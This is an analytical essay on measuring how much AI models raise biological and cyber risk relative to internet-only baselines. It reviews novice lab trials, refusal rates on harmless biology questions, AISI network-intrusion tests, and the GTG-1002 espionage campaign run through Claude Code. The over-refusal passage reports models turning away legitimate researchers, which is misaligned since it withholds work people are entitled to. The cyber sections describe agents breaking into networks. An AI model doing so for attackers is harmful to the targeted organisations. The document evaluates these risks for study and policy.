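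Anthropic has moved some way in this direction. Since February 2026, its policy has required Risk Reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models. Assessing them together should make it harder for many small increases in risk to go unnoticed, at least within one company.

### Textbooks and refusals

If evaluators ask only what a person can do with a tool, a good microbiology textbook looks dangerous, and so does a university degree. Both increase the number of people who could, in principle, make something harmful, but nobody proposes to restrict them for that reason.

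OpenAI faced a version of this problem with nuclear weapons. It acknowledges that basic information about their design is public, but a model that recites this information creates little danger, because much of the necessary expertise is classified and the materials are very hard to get. OpenAI studies nuclear and radiological risks without setting formal thresholds for them, and its definition for radiological threats depends on whether a model could "meaningfully counterfactually enable" their creation. The word "counterfactually" explicitly brings back the comparison with a baseline, in a field where much information is public but hard to use.

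When a harmless ability is called dangerous, the safeguards that follow also stop people with good reasons to ask. Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work at SecureBio, measured this with 542 questions written by biologists with doctorates. They considered 398 too risky for a model to answer for the general public. The other 144 were harmless, though some were about sensitive subjects in general terms. They asked 52 models each question ten times and had three other models judge whether the replies contained what the user had asked for.

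Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, equivalent to refusing about 34 of the 144, and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%. These two models also refused the risky questions most reliably, at 96.4% and 95.5%. Marshall and colleagues connect Anthropic's strongest refusals with its ASL-3 protections, which apply to its most capable models. So researchers whose harmless questions were refused bore part of the burden of a decision that Anthropic had based on doubt.

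Sonnet 4.6's refusals clustered around subjects close to the boundary, which Marshall and colleagues had included on purpose. Their questions weren't a sample of what scientists ask, so the model doesn't refuse a quarter of all biology questions. But people who work on vaccines or biosafety often ask questions near that boundary. If one in 100,000 such questions came from someone planning an attack, a model that refused 24% of the harmless ones would turn away about 24,000 legitimate questions for each dangerous one it received.

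The refusals might still be justified if they prevented enough harm. But DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, answered 379 of the 398 risky questions, so a wrongdoer whom Claude refused could ask it instead. This suggests that some refusals burden researchers and protect nobody, but it doesn't prove it. Marshall and colleagues checked whether a model gave an answer, not whether the answer was good, and open models still trail the best closed ones. To know what Claude's refusals achieve, we would have to compare the help Claude withholds with the help DeepSeek gives, which is a post-AI baseline.

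Better safeguards can reduce what legitimate users lose. When the researchers retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, it refused 73.5% of the risky questions, up from 45.5% in May, while its results on harmless questions changed by no more than about two points. Marshall and colleagues also propose opening part of the risky material to verified researchers. OpenAI similarly limited access to Astra's cyber abilities and planned to release the rest publicly.

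### Setting the threshold above the textbook

Supporters of direct judgement can answer the textbook problem by setting the threshold above anything a textbook makes possible, so that only unusually capable systems exceed it.

In the hospital example, the government's limit of $100 million corresponds to a success rate of 2%, since 500 attempts at 2% make ten successes. But people with a search engine already succeed 4% of the time, so a system that added nothing to search would fail at a 2% threshold. To avoid this, the government might raise the threshold to 6%. That would lead to the same decisions as a rule that no model may add more than two points to search, so the threshold would still depend on the search baseline.

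With a fixed threshold, the government has to measure or estimate only once what people can do with search. It can then test each new model without recruiting another control group and trying to keep that group away from AI. Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, a fixed threshold also keeps many small increases from adding up unnoticed.

The disadvantage is that a hidden baseline can go out of date without anyone noticing. If hospitals improve their defences and the success rate with search falls from 4% to 1%, a model that raises it to 5% makes attacks five times as likely to succeed, yet it passes. If better public tools raise the rate with search to 7%, every model that performs as well as search fails, and companies have to add safeguards that achieve nothing. A government that published the 4% baseline alongside the 6% threshold would at least let outsiders see when the threshold needed revising.

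The problem nearly disappears when the baseline is close to zero, because a threshold of 6% is then almost the same as an uplift of 6 points. OpenAI draws roughly this distinction between its High level, for abilities that significantly increase existing dangers, and its Critical level, for those that bring a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent". Someone must still look at the world without the model to decide that there is no precedent, but they don't have to measure the baseline precisely.

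Whether the Critical cyber threshold meets this condition depends on the attacker. A novice can't find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems with a search engine, so nearly everything such a model does for them is new. An intelligence agency already employs people who find such flaws, so the model would mainly help it find more of them, faster and more cheaply. OpenAI's definition doesn't distinguish between these attackers. That is reasonable for a model anyone can use, because novices far outnumber intelligence agencies. If only governments and vetted security companies have access, the baseline is no longer close to zero, and the threshold alone is a much weaker guide to how much danger the model adds.

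## Biology: what trials with an internet-only control group have found

RAND's exercise and OpenAI's trial, both from early 2024, compared chatbots with the internet on written plans and answers. Researchers have since repeated the comparison with stronger models and longer tasks, and two teams have run it in a laboratory. AI helped untrained people a great deal with tasks they could finish on a screen, but much less, and possibly not at all, with hands-on work.

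### Tasks on a screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, usually one each. Those with AI could switch between several leading models from mid-2025, while those without it had the ordinary internet. The most involved tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

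The abstract reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group, but that figure is a ratio of odds, not accuracy. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a 5% chance of a right answer means odds of about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or a chance of about 18%. This fits the adjusted accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report, about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it. Novices with AI were therefore about three and a half times as accurate, which is still a large gain. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to an accuracy with AI of 12% to 27% if the control group's true rate is 5%.

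| Test (average score out of 1) | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Designing DNA pieces, from ABC-Bench | 0.17 | 0.78 | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.58 | 0.53 | – |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, though, so lack of time may explain part of the gap. The test format also makes the control group look worse than it might in another format. Several tests ask for every correct statement in a list of four to ten. Someone guessing at a list of five would get it completely right about 3% of the time, so a score of 5% is barely better than guessing.

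Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight sets of tasks on which AI didn't help. The organisers had given participants the scientific paper that described the key method, and Zhang and colleagues think this made the task one of reading rather than searching. If so, a good part of AI's advantage on the other tests may have come from finding the right material. The search comparison was designed to measure that kind of help, which was large in 2025. But this test is weak evidence, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

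On most of the tests, the models scored higher alone than novices did using them. The best model working alone scored 0.49 on a molecular biology test, compared with 0.25 for novices who could ask the models anything. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models of spring 2026 scored between 55% and 61% by themselves on the Virology Capabilities Test, about as well as teams of leading virologists. Novices often failed to get or use correct answers that the models could provide. Some asked poor questions, and others distrusted good answers. 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Refusals were a less common obstacle, and about nine in ten participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with safeguards.

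### Tasks at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest published trial of AI help with laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks for four hours a day in a fully equipped laboratory. Together the tasks resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used harmless substitutes and kept the tasks separate. They gave participants goals and safety training, but no instructions.

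An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to the internet alone and 77 to the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was how many people completed all three core tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production). Five did so with the internet alone (6.6%) and four with AI (5.2%). The counts below for each task are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

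| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
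| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The result for the core tasks is consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. The organisers had planned for 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, and a panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An 80% chance would have required roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

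Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, says that one or two lucky participants can swing a result like this. The counts suggest that these participants may have been able rather than lucky. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so anyone who managed both DNA assembly and virus production had completed the core tasks. If success at DNA assembly had been unrelated to success at virus production, we would expect about two people in each group to manage both, instead of five and four. The same few people tended to succeed at everything, so the comparison depends heavily on which group they happened to be in. Among the traits that Hong and colleagues examined, only a score on a test of reasoning with shapes clearly predicted success at cell culture.

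After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. It assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are similar, so the evidence from each task informs the estimates for the rest. As a result, it puts the ratio for the core tasks at 1.32, although the raw counts give 0.79. For a typical task of this kind it estimates 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model is right. The model gives about an 85% chance that AI helped at all. A threefold gain is unlikely by this estimate, but the interval includes both a doubling and a modest loss.

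AI also seems to have helped people get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet-only group reached the step. An unfinished step does no harm in a real attack, but someone with more than eight weeks might finish it.

A smaller trial is reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work had three days to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter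 of the time.

The paper reports four successes with AI and three without after a second attempt, but it describes only two without AI, one from each attempt. Either way, the numbers are too small to show much. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task was too easy for measuring uplift, because people without AI could mostly do it. They recommend a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete. Hong's trial shows the risk in that advice. If almost nobody in the AI group can complete the task either, the final outcome provides very little evidence, and researchers have to rely on the smaller steps.

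The Los Alamos team would go further and replace formal significance tests in such trials with detailed records of where people get stuck. These records can be useful. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. But a company deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold needs to know how much the model helps, and a list of mistakes doesn't measure that.

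### Did AI help people grow cells?

Among everyone who entered Hong's trial, 69% succeeded at cell culture with AI and 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The difference was significant (p = 0.025) only among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, where the success rate was 80% with AI and 63% without. Summaries of the trial sometimes say that AI significantly improved cell culture without mentioning that this holds only for the smaller group.

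The first figure deserves more weight because the second leaves out people who stopped coming. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but leaving people out can undo this, for instance if frustrated people quit one group more readily than the other. Here the exclusions probably caused little bias, because they were nearly equal, at 12 people from the control group and 13 from the AI group. Hong and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which check only for an improvement, and did not correct for testing several tasks. A two-sided test would roughly double both p-values. The Bonferroni correction that OpenAI applied in 2024 would have required a p-value below 0.01 for five tasks, and neither result meets that threshold.

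The evidence on speed is stronger. Over the trial period, people with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, with a p-value of 0.02 in the full group. Hong and colleagues say that AI improved performance on this task, citing the time and the number of attempts. That is a fair reading of the data, although the planned test of success rates did not come out positive.

### How the organisers kept AI out of the control group

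Hong's trial policed its control group more strictly than any other trial of this size. The organisers supplied the participants' laptops and phones, and firewalls on the devices and network blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Software recorded which sites and programs people used, and the two groups worked in separate rooms. The organisers also forbade participants to study the tasks at home, but firewalls could not enforce this. In an exit survey, four of the 76 control participants admitted using AI, in no more than a quarter of the sessions. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. Even if those four had got the full benefit of AI, the trial would have understated the true gap between the groups by only about 5%.

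Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. They told the control group to use Google's plain "Web" results, which leave out the AI summary, and their platform logged every request to its own models. They acknowledge that someone could have used a chatbot elsewhere. Their main safeguard was that most of the people answering written questions were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for right answers, so they had little reason to cheat. A few participants found the exact questions from two public tests online. The team ended data collection early for one test and, for the other, asked participants not to look at the answers. Secret AI use by the control group would have narrowed the gap between the groups, so it can't explain why the gap was wide.

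At Los Alamos, staff watched all ten volunteers throughout, mainly for safety, and a specialist offered help to anyone in either group who got stuck. The "internet only" group therefore had expert help as well as the internet.

Hong's rules had no such exception. The organisers wanted to simulate a novice with no outside help, so they let both groups read discussion forums but not post on them, and blocked email, messaging and chat rooms. The obvious objection is that few determined people would restrict themselves this way. They would ask strangers on forums or write to specialists, and eight weeks is long enough to get replies.

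The ban probably made AI look more useful than it is, because a chatbot that answers follow-up questions partly replaces a helpful stranger and so should add more for someone who can't ask one. The trial still found little uplift, so on this point the objection supports the sceptics. But AI might help a novice ask strangers better questions, which the trial couldn't detect. Allowing forums might also have raised the very low success rates in both groups, which would have made any difference easier to see.

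The design was also unrealistic because the organisers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that their participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project by themselves.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

When the trial came out, many readers took it as evidence that a lack of practical skill, not of information, keeps novices from making dangerous things. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, DNA assembly. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a method for joining them, which they could work out entirely on a computer.

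In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials, and 56 of those requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed. Most people therefore seemed to have known what to do but failed to do it, although many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

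| What happened to the 77 people with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used a workable approach but failed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people tried an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had made a mistake before practical skill could matter.

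Much of the wrong planning came from the models. In the transcripts, they frequently gave incorrect advice, and Hong and colleagues had also noted that models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for this task. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Novices can't easily tell such answers from correct ones. Participants who used the models more heavily didn't do better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

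These counts give both terms in the sceptics' formula, P = f × g. For this task, f, the chance of getting the necessary information, was 38% (29 out of 77), and g, the chance of completing the rest, was 41%, so P was the observed 16%. Even for people who had both the internet and the best chatbots of the day, f was well under half, whereas the sceptics expect it to be close to its maximum.

This leaves much more room for better advice to help. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have finished, or 32%, compared with 18% in the control group. This estimate is optimistic because the people who spotted the models' mistakes may have been more capable in the laboratory, in which case the others would have succeeded less often even with the right plan. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how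 the others would have done.

Wrong answers from the models help to explain why AI added nothing on this task, but the task was also hard for people who never saw those answers. In the control group, which had no advice from a model, 14 of 76 people succeeded, slightly more than in the group with AI.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that most hindered participants. The models pick the right pieces of DNA and the right method where the mid-2025 models got them wrong, and they handle vague or badly written questions much better. The second improvement may matter more, because novices often ask such questions. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials could find more uplift, but nobody appears to have tested this by repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models. Their organisation has argued for some time that the danger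 is greater than people think.

### People who already have training

Trials usually recruit novices, partly because novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a mass attack if they could. A country of 300 million would then have 300 such people, but on average only 0.2 of them would be among its 200,000 biologists with doctorates. A malicious biologist would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a malicious novice for the two groups to be equally dangerous.

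That may be plausible if a novice's chance is close to zero. The anthrax letters of 2001 probably came from a senior American biodefence researcher, and people with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect. Trained people can also notice when a model is wrong, so they are likely to benefit from a better model earlier than novices. If a trial detects danger only when novices succeed, it may therefore detect it late.

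The main evidence about experts comes from Anthropic's system cards, which describe the safety tests of each new model. According to the 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well with the model as with the internet alone on a written task about reconstructing a virus. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports an average score of 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone. The trial had a few dozen participants, and the difference was statistically significant. None of the plans was fully workable.

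The second ratio, 1.73, doesn't mean that the newer model helps less, because the highest possible ratio falls as the control group's score rises. When the control group scores 0.37, the ratio can't exceed 2.7 even if everyone with the model gets full marks. The difference in scores is easier to interpret. It is 0.27, or nearly three points out of ten, whereas GPT-4 raised biologists' scores by less than one point out of ten in OpenAI's 2024 trial. The tasks and marking differ, so the comparison is rough, but the larger increase is hard to attribute to marking alone.

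These trials measured written plans and did not test whether the biologists could carry them out. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of AI help for people with training. This gap is serious because trained people already have many of the practical skills whose absence held back Hong's novices, and better advice might be what they lack.

### How hard practical skill is to learn

The dispute over tacit knowledge is partly about what the term covers. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (SecureBio, October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak complain that people use the term for everything from handling a pipette to the judgement of a senior scientist. They rank these skills by learning time. Manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Following a protocol correctly and recognising common failures take weeks to months. Adapting a protocol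 to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing undocumented failures takes years.

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the easier laboratory skills. As evidence that ordinary people can learn these skills, they cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science awarded in the United States in 2022, and the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, an international contest in engineering organisms. They conclude that people's inexperience in the laboratory is a poor safeguard.

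Their examples are weaker evidence than they seem, since nearly all of those students had teachers, equipment and somebody to ask. Hong's control group is better evidence, because its members had no teacher. After eight weeks, 78% of them could measure small volumes to the required standard and 55% could keep a cell culture going. The organisers had expected far fewer to manage the cell culture, because people traditionally learn the skills it needs from a mentor. Jia and colleagues seem to be right about the easier tasks.

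The results on the harder tasks fit the other side's view at least as well. Only 12% of the control group and 18% of the AI group managed to produce virus, even though they were given every material. In Hindustan Times, Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, says that releasing a deadly agent takes more than putting DNA or RNA into cells and hoping for a virus. According to the same article, knowing why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it is an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone. Jia and colleagues agree that such judgement takes years to develop, but the two sides disagree about whether an attacker needs it. The answer depends on the particular weapon, which neither side can discuss in much detail in public.

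AI could also supply some of this judgement itself. Models do better than most experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, but a test question already contains the facts that matter. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the unsorted records of real projects, up to a decision the laboratory had made, and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria, and the weakest met 18%. The agents read past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge.

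This resembles ARTEMIS, the hacking system that could exploit flaws once someone had hinted where they were. An expert could supply the hint, but a novice probably wouldn't know what to say. If that is right, agents will help people who already have some judgement more than those who have none, at least for now. The test is also limited because it comes from a company that builds such systems, has only 20 tasks, and marks agents against one laboratory's decisions, which may not have been the only good choices.

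### Chat assistants and agents

None of these trials seems to have given people an agent that would do a large part of the work for them. In Hong's trial, participants typed questions and uploaded photographs, about 23 prompts a day on average, and then did everything themselves. Zhang's participants and the Los Alamos volunteers could use the closest thing to agents, research modes in which a model searches the web by itself and writes a report. These modes take many steps, but they deliver only information, which the user still has to understand and apply.

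The trials therefore can't show what an agent adds to a novice's chances of success, and the weak laboratory result is not evidence that agents are harmless. Hong and colleagues warn against using their study to estimate the effect of models with extra tools, such as software that automates laboratory work, or to estimate the worst case.

Their data suggest where an agent might matter. In the DNA task, 31 people failed because they had chosen the wrong pieces or the wrong method. An agent with the right software could make those choices without needing the novice to ask a good question, and the agents that took ABC-Bench scored well on a similar task. The 17 people who never requested any materials might also have got further if an agent had done the planning. An agent would have helped much less with the 17 who had a workable approach but failed in the laboratory, unless it controlled a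 robot or could watch their work and correct them. Zhang's finding that models alone did better than novices with models also suggests that agents could help, since much of the models' ability was lost because of the novices' instructions, and an agent needs fewer instructions.

In biology, the internet-only control group is less out of date than the AI help that researchers gave the other group. People with only the internet still show how far an untrained person gets today without AI, provided the organisers can keep AI away from them. A useful trial would add a third group with agents to the two in Hong's trial, and let everyone post questions online. The organisers would also have to record how often people in each group needed expertise they didn't have, because an agent that succeeds only with an expert's help is little use to a novice.

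Tests of agents working alone are much quicker to run, which is probably why there are more of them. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which agents must interpret raw results, because everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images. Researchers can run such a test within days of a new model's release. Hong's trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out six months later. The analysis of why the models had failed came out nine months after that, and by then newer models had stopped making some of the mistakes it described.

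## Cyber: what tests and real operations show when AI carries out the steps

In cyber, unlike in biology, AI agents already carry out most of the steps of an attack, both in tests and against real organisations. This is therefore where the comparison with a search engine is most likely to fail.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has tested models since 2023 on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model has to find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. Because each puzzle tests only one skill and a real attack takes dozens of steps in the right order across many machines, AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones.

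An attack on this network has 32 steps, from the first survey to a complete takeover, and AISI estimates that they would take a person 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses some of the results, the steps form nine milestones and the agent works on a virtual machine with standard security tools. An attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

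AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck, since two equally able models would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. But the newer version also passed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Decoder reports that no other model had passed it.

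The test networks had no security staff and few defensive tools, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, and began building harder tests.

The hardest test so far is Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has much stronger protections, and its builders planted no route for an attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had broken in.

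| Simulated network | Model | Reported | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
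| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes out of twelve are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be very high for a network with no planted weakness.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists several limits to the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no human or AI responded to the intrusion. One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no login details. AISI plans to correct this and test attacks that begin outside the network as well as inside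 it.

None of these limits explains why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its earlier simulations. The result also fits OpenAI's judgement in September that Astra had crossed its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The result doesn't show how far the Astra models are ahead of Anthropic's. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* calls the Astra models "far more capable" than Mythos Preview at finding a way in, but AISI has yet to test other companies' models on Zero Energy.

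Agents have also succeeded outside simulations. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) counts the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as a complete intrusion into a real network. The break-in happened during testing, not through deliberate misuse.

### Why a search engine has no score

AISI's score is the number of steps an attacker completes inside the network. A search engine doesn't issue commands to the machines there, so by itself it would complete 0 of the 32 steps, however useful searching might be to a person carrying out the attack. To get a score for search, researchers would have to ask people to attempt the attack with a browser and count the steps they complete.

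AISI hasn't published such a test, so we have to estimate the result. A specialist with standard tools should be able to finish The Last Ones, since AISI's 20-hour figure is for skilled work. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues assumed for professional testers, those 20 hours would cost $1,200.

A novice with a search engine would probably fail almost every time, because small chances of failure multiply over a long attack. If a person has the same chance q of managing each step, and never gets a second try, the chance of finishing all 32 is

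q³².

| Chance of managing each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

If good search results raise a novice's chance of success at each step from 80% to 90%, the chance of finishing rises about fortyfold, but the novice still fails more than 96 times in 100. These figures are rough, because real steps vary in difficulty and both people and agents can try again. They help explain why agents' scores rose so quickly. In this simple model, raising an agent's success rate at each step from about 96% to about 98% doubles its chance of finishing, from 30% to 60%.

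The AI also had no internet search in the Zero Energy test. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying it ran every test with the internet off. The models had presumably learned a great deal from public pages during training, so a sceptic can still say that most of what they knew was public. But a person who had read the same pages would still have had to do the work, which took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168 in a typical run. That would buy less than three hours of a professional's time at $60 an hour. Nobody has reported how long Zero Energy would take a professional, so the saving is unknown.

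The cost also leaves out the work of the attacker, who has to get a model without safeguards, connect it to the right network and give it a goal. AISI did this for the agents. It didn't measure how much they would help a human attacker, which requires trials with people.

### Trials with novices

Researchers were comparing AI with search in cyber as early as June 2023, when DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research unit, ran a set of cyber war games for people with varying technical experience. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) reports that participants could use either ChatGPT or search engines and other online resources. The games therefore compared a chatbot with search, whereas the biology trials added a chatbot to search. The accompanying analysis suggested that both skilled and unskilled attackers might benefit in some phases of an attack, especially in tricking people into giving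 up access.

RAND later ran a trial in which participants at several skill levels attempted three complete attack sequences, with or without AI models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports that the differences in completion were generally not statistically significant. Novices with AI did 18 percentage points better on the easiest sequence. Almost everyone failed the harder sequences with or without AI, so, as in the laboratory trial of Hong and colleagues, those sequences reveal little about how much AI helped.

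Novices also made some progress with AI in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight scenarios. Those with AI-written code completed 0.88 more steps on average than those with only the internet (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71), and did better in seven of the eight scenarios. This is one of the few published results that compare AI-written code with an internet-only baseline. An extra step may help little in a long attack, though, unless the person can also manage the rest.

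People who already have hacking skills may gain more from AI. Hack The Box, a company that sells hacking practice, ran a three-day contest with 36 puzzles and compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. IT Brief New Zealand reports that AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among the elite teams. Less skilled teams did less well with AI. The teams weren't randomly assigned, so those with agents may have been better to begin with. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the subject.

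In RAND's study, by contrast, novices appeared to gain most. Both results could hold if a chatbot mainly fills gaps in a beginner's knowledge, while an agent is more useful to people who can direct it. But most of the differences RAND found were too uncertain to support a firm explanation.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one newcomer through puzzle contests with an agent system and compared the results with those of contestants who had no agents. The findings suggest that AI let the newcomer think about strategy before learning many of the techniques. The newcomer was already a skilled IT professional, so this is weak evidence about people who don't know how computers work.

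RAND soon revised its view. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with humans and concluded that AI as of April 2026 had made offensive skills much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. By RAND's own assessment, a null result went out of date in less than a year, which makes it a poor basis for decisions about current models.

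Comparing agents with humans doesn't measure what a novice can get an agent to do. Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial in which novices direct a late-2026 agent while a control group has only the internet.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into "a handful". Anthropic banned the accounts over the following ten days and warned the organisations affected.

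Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It describes people as supervisors who made the main decisions.

| Stage | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations |
| Surveying a network and finding a way in | Nearly all of it | Approved the move from surveying to attacking |
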